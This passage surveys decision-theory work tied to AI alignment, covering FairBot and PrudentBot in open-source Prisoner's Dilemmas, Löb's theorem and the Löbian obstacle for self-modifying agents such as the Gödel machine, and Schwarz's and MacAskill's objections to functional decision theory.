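Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates. This works even if the programs differ or use different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common. If arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. A practical version would search only proofs up to some length, and if the limit is large enough, a bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result.

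FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. LaVictoire and colleagues use the example of a cold virus to defend exploiting such a program. A person with a cold can help the virus by going out and infecting others, and the virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. This has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

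Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. The second proof needs a slightly stronger system than arithmetic alone. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof of cooperation, and one can't prove in arithmetic that no such proof exists without also assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

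A CDT agent asked to submit a program for this game could submit PrudentBot without changing its decision theory, since the opponent reads the program and responds to it. Two PrudentBots playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium. The result is therefore less useful to an agent that is already playing than to one choosing a program to play in its place. LaVictoire and colleagues treat access to source code as a limiting case and expect real agents to have only partial information about each other.

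Löb's theorem can also cause problems for an agent that chooses actions by searching for proofs about them. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it first finds a proof of that statement, it takes the $5, which makes the statement true because its first half is false. Since finding a proof would make the statement true, the statement can be provable by Löb's theorem. The agent may then reject the $10 with no reason other than this proof.

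### Trusting a successor

An agent that adopts a better decision rule has to judge the program that will replace it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, does this by searching for proofs while it runs a problem-solving program. Unlike AIXItl, it can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

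Suppose the machine is considering a successor that will take an action whenever it proves, in the same formal system, that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the machine must show that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. For each action, this means proving □φ → φ, where φ is the claim that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove this only if it can prove φ itself, which means checking the action in advance. But the purpose of a cleverer successor is to find actions that the machine hasn't considered. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

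A machine could use a stronger proof system than its successor's and prove the successor's system sound. Each generation would then need a weaker system than the one before, so a machine that started with ten levels of strength could trust only ten generations. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat reasoning about a smarter successor as a separate research problem from decision theory.

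Yudkowsky and Dai had discussed the Gödel machine's version of the problem in October 2004. Yudkowsky suggested keeping changes to the proof checker separate from other rewrites. Dai replied that this was unnecessary if the axioms allowed a new checker only when it provably accepted exactly the same proofs, but faster. This rule avoids the obstacle because the machine can show that two checkers agree without showing that either is right. Dai acknowledged that it also rules out most interesting improvements. Yudkowsky (2004) answered that useful shortcuts work only most of the time, and knew of no formal system for proving that a rewrite would probably help. Dai added that the machine could not correct a carelessly defined utility function, and described this as a problem inherited from AIXI.

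### What if the algorithm had given another answer?

FDT and UDT require the agent to imagine its own algorithm returning something else. If the algorithm is deterministic and returns "one box", then "it returns two boxes" is a contradiction, like 2 + 2 = 5. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to reason about such impossibilities. One uses diagrams like TDT's, and the other searches for proofs about what each action implies. Nobody has a general method for drawing the diagrams, and the proof search is vulnerable to the $5-and-$10 problem. In 2009 Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the answers.

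There is also no agreed measure of similarity between algorithms. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts the bits saved by describing an agent and its environment together, but that number doesn't show whether two agents will make the same move. For example, adding the word "not" before a program's output barely changes its description but makes it always do the opposite.

Dai raised a practical form of this question soon after proposing UDT. In his example, two people each design an AI, and the AIs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without access to each other's code. Dai argued that the designers decide independently, so each should make an AI that defects, even if this requires an exception to its decision rule. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who predicts that both designers will defect for the same reason has already treated their decisions as connected, but neither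 he nor Dai could calculate how strong the connection was.

A mixed population creates another difficulty. Suppose that 90% of agents use TDT, 10% use CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet in random pairs. The TDT agents all cooperate because each then earns an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while each would earn 1 if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and earn an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A CDT agent here has no reason to become a TDT agent, which weakens the claim that CDT agents would generally replace themselves. It might have one if others could read its code and respond.

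Kosoy proposed that learning agents could settle such games by "haggling". Each agent starts by aiming for its best possible result and gradually lowers its demands until some group of players can guarantee what its members demand. Similar agents in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma end up cooperating, but sufficiently different ones can still both defect. Kosoy claimed that the result would always be efficient, then withdrew the claim during the discussion.

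Becoming updateless about mathematics is harder still. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of π. The best policy is one chosen before anyone has calculated the digit. But an agent that knows too little mathematics can't choose a policy well, and an agent that has calculated the digit will want to keep its $100. Dai now doubts that UDT is on the right track. Kosoy thinks later work supports UDT's main intuition but not its original formulations.

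### Schwarz and MacAskill

Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and later published the objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The objections begin from Lewis's defence of two-boxing. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to judge a choice by how well agents of that type generally fare instead of by its results for the agent making it.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also knows that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Since nothing he does now can prevent his own birth, a CDT agent in his position would have no children and live a better life.

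A defender can reply that the comparison gives the CDT agent an FDT father. If every agent's father had used the same theory as the agent, the CDT agent's father would have had no children either. But this reply assumes that we should compare whole families of agents, which Schwarz denies.

The philosopher William MacAskill made the objection more vivid in 2019 with an example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left is free. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. She has been wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and a note in which she explains that she predicted it would take the right-hand box. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box and burn to death to save $100.

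Defenders accept this. An agent that always goes left meets the bomb once in 10²⁴ games and saves $100 in all the others, while an agent that goes right pays every time. Anyone who accepts a tiny risk of death to save money, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop, has made a similar trade. MacAskill replies that the agent no longer faces a tiny risk, because the bomb is in plain view. Before the prediction, almost anyone would choose the policy of going left, but almost nobody would follow it after seeing the bomb.

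MacAskill also argued that FDT depends on whether two processes compute the same function, and that there may be no fact about this. In his example, two calculators do the same sums, but one comes from a culture in which the minus sign marks positive numbers. Whether they compute the same function depends on how people read the display. If the same is true of an agent and a predictor's model of it, then whether FDT recommends one box or two could also depend on interpretation. Defenders can answer that FDT depends on whether the predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm returned something else, regardless of how anyone labels the symbols. But that answer relies on the same impossible supposition, that an algorithm returns something other than what it does, which FDT has yet to explain.
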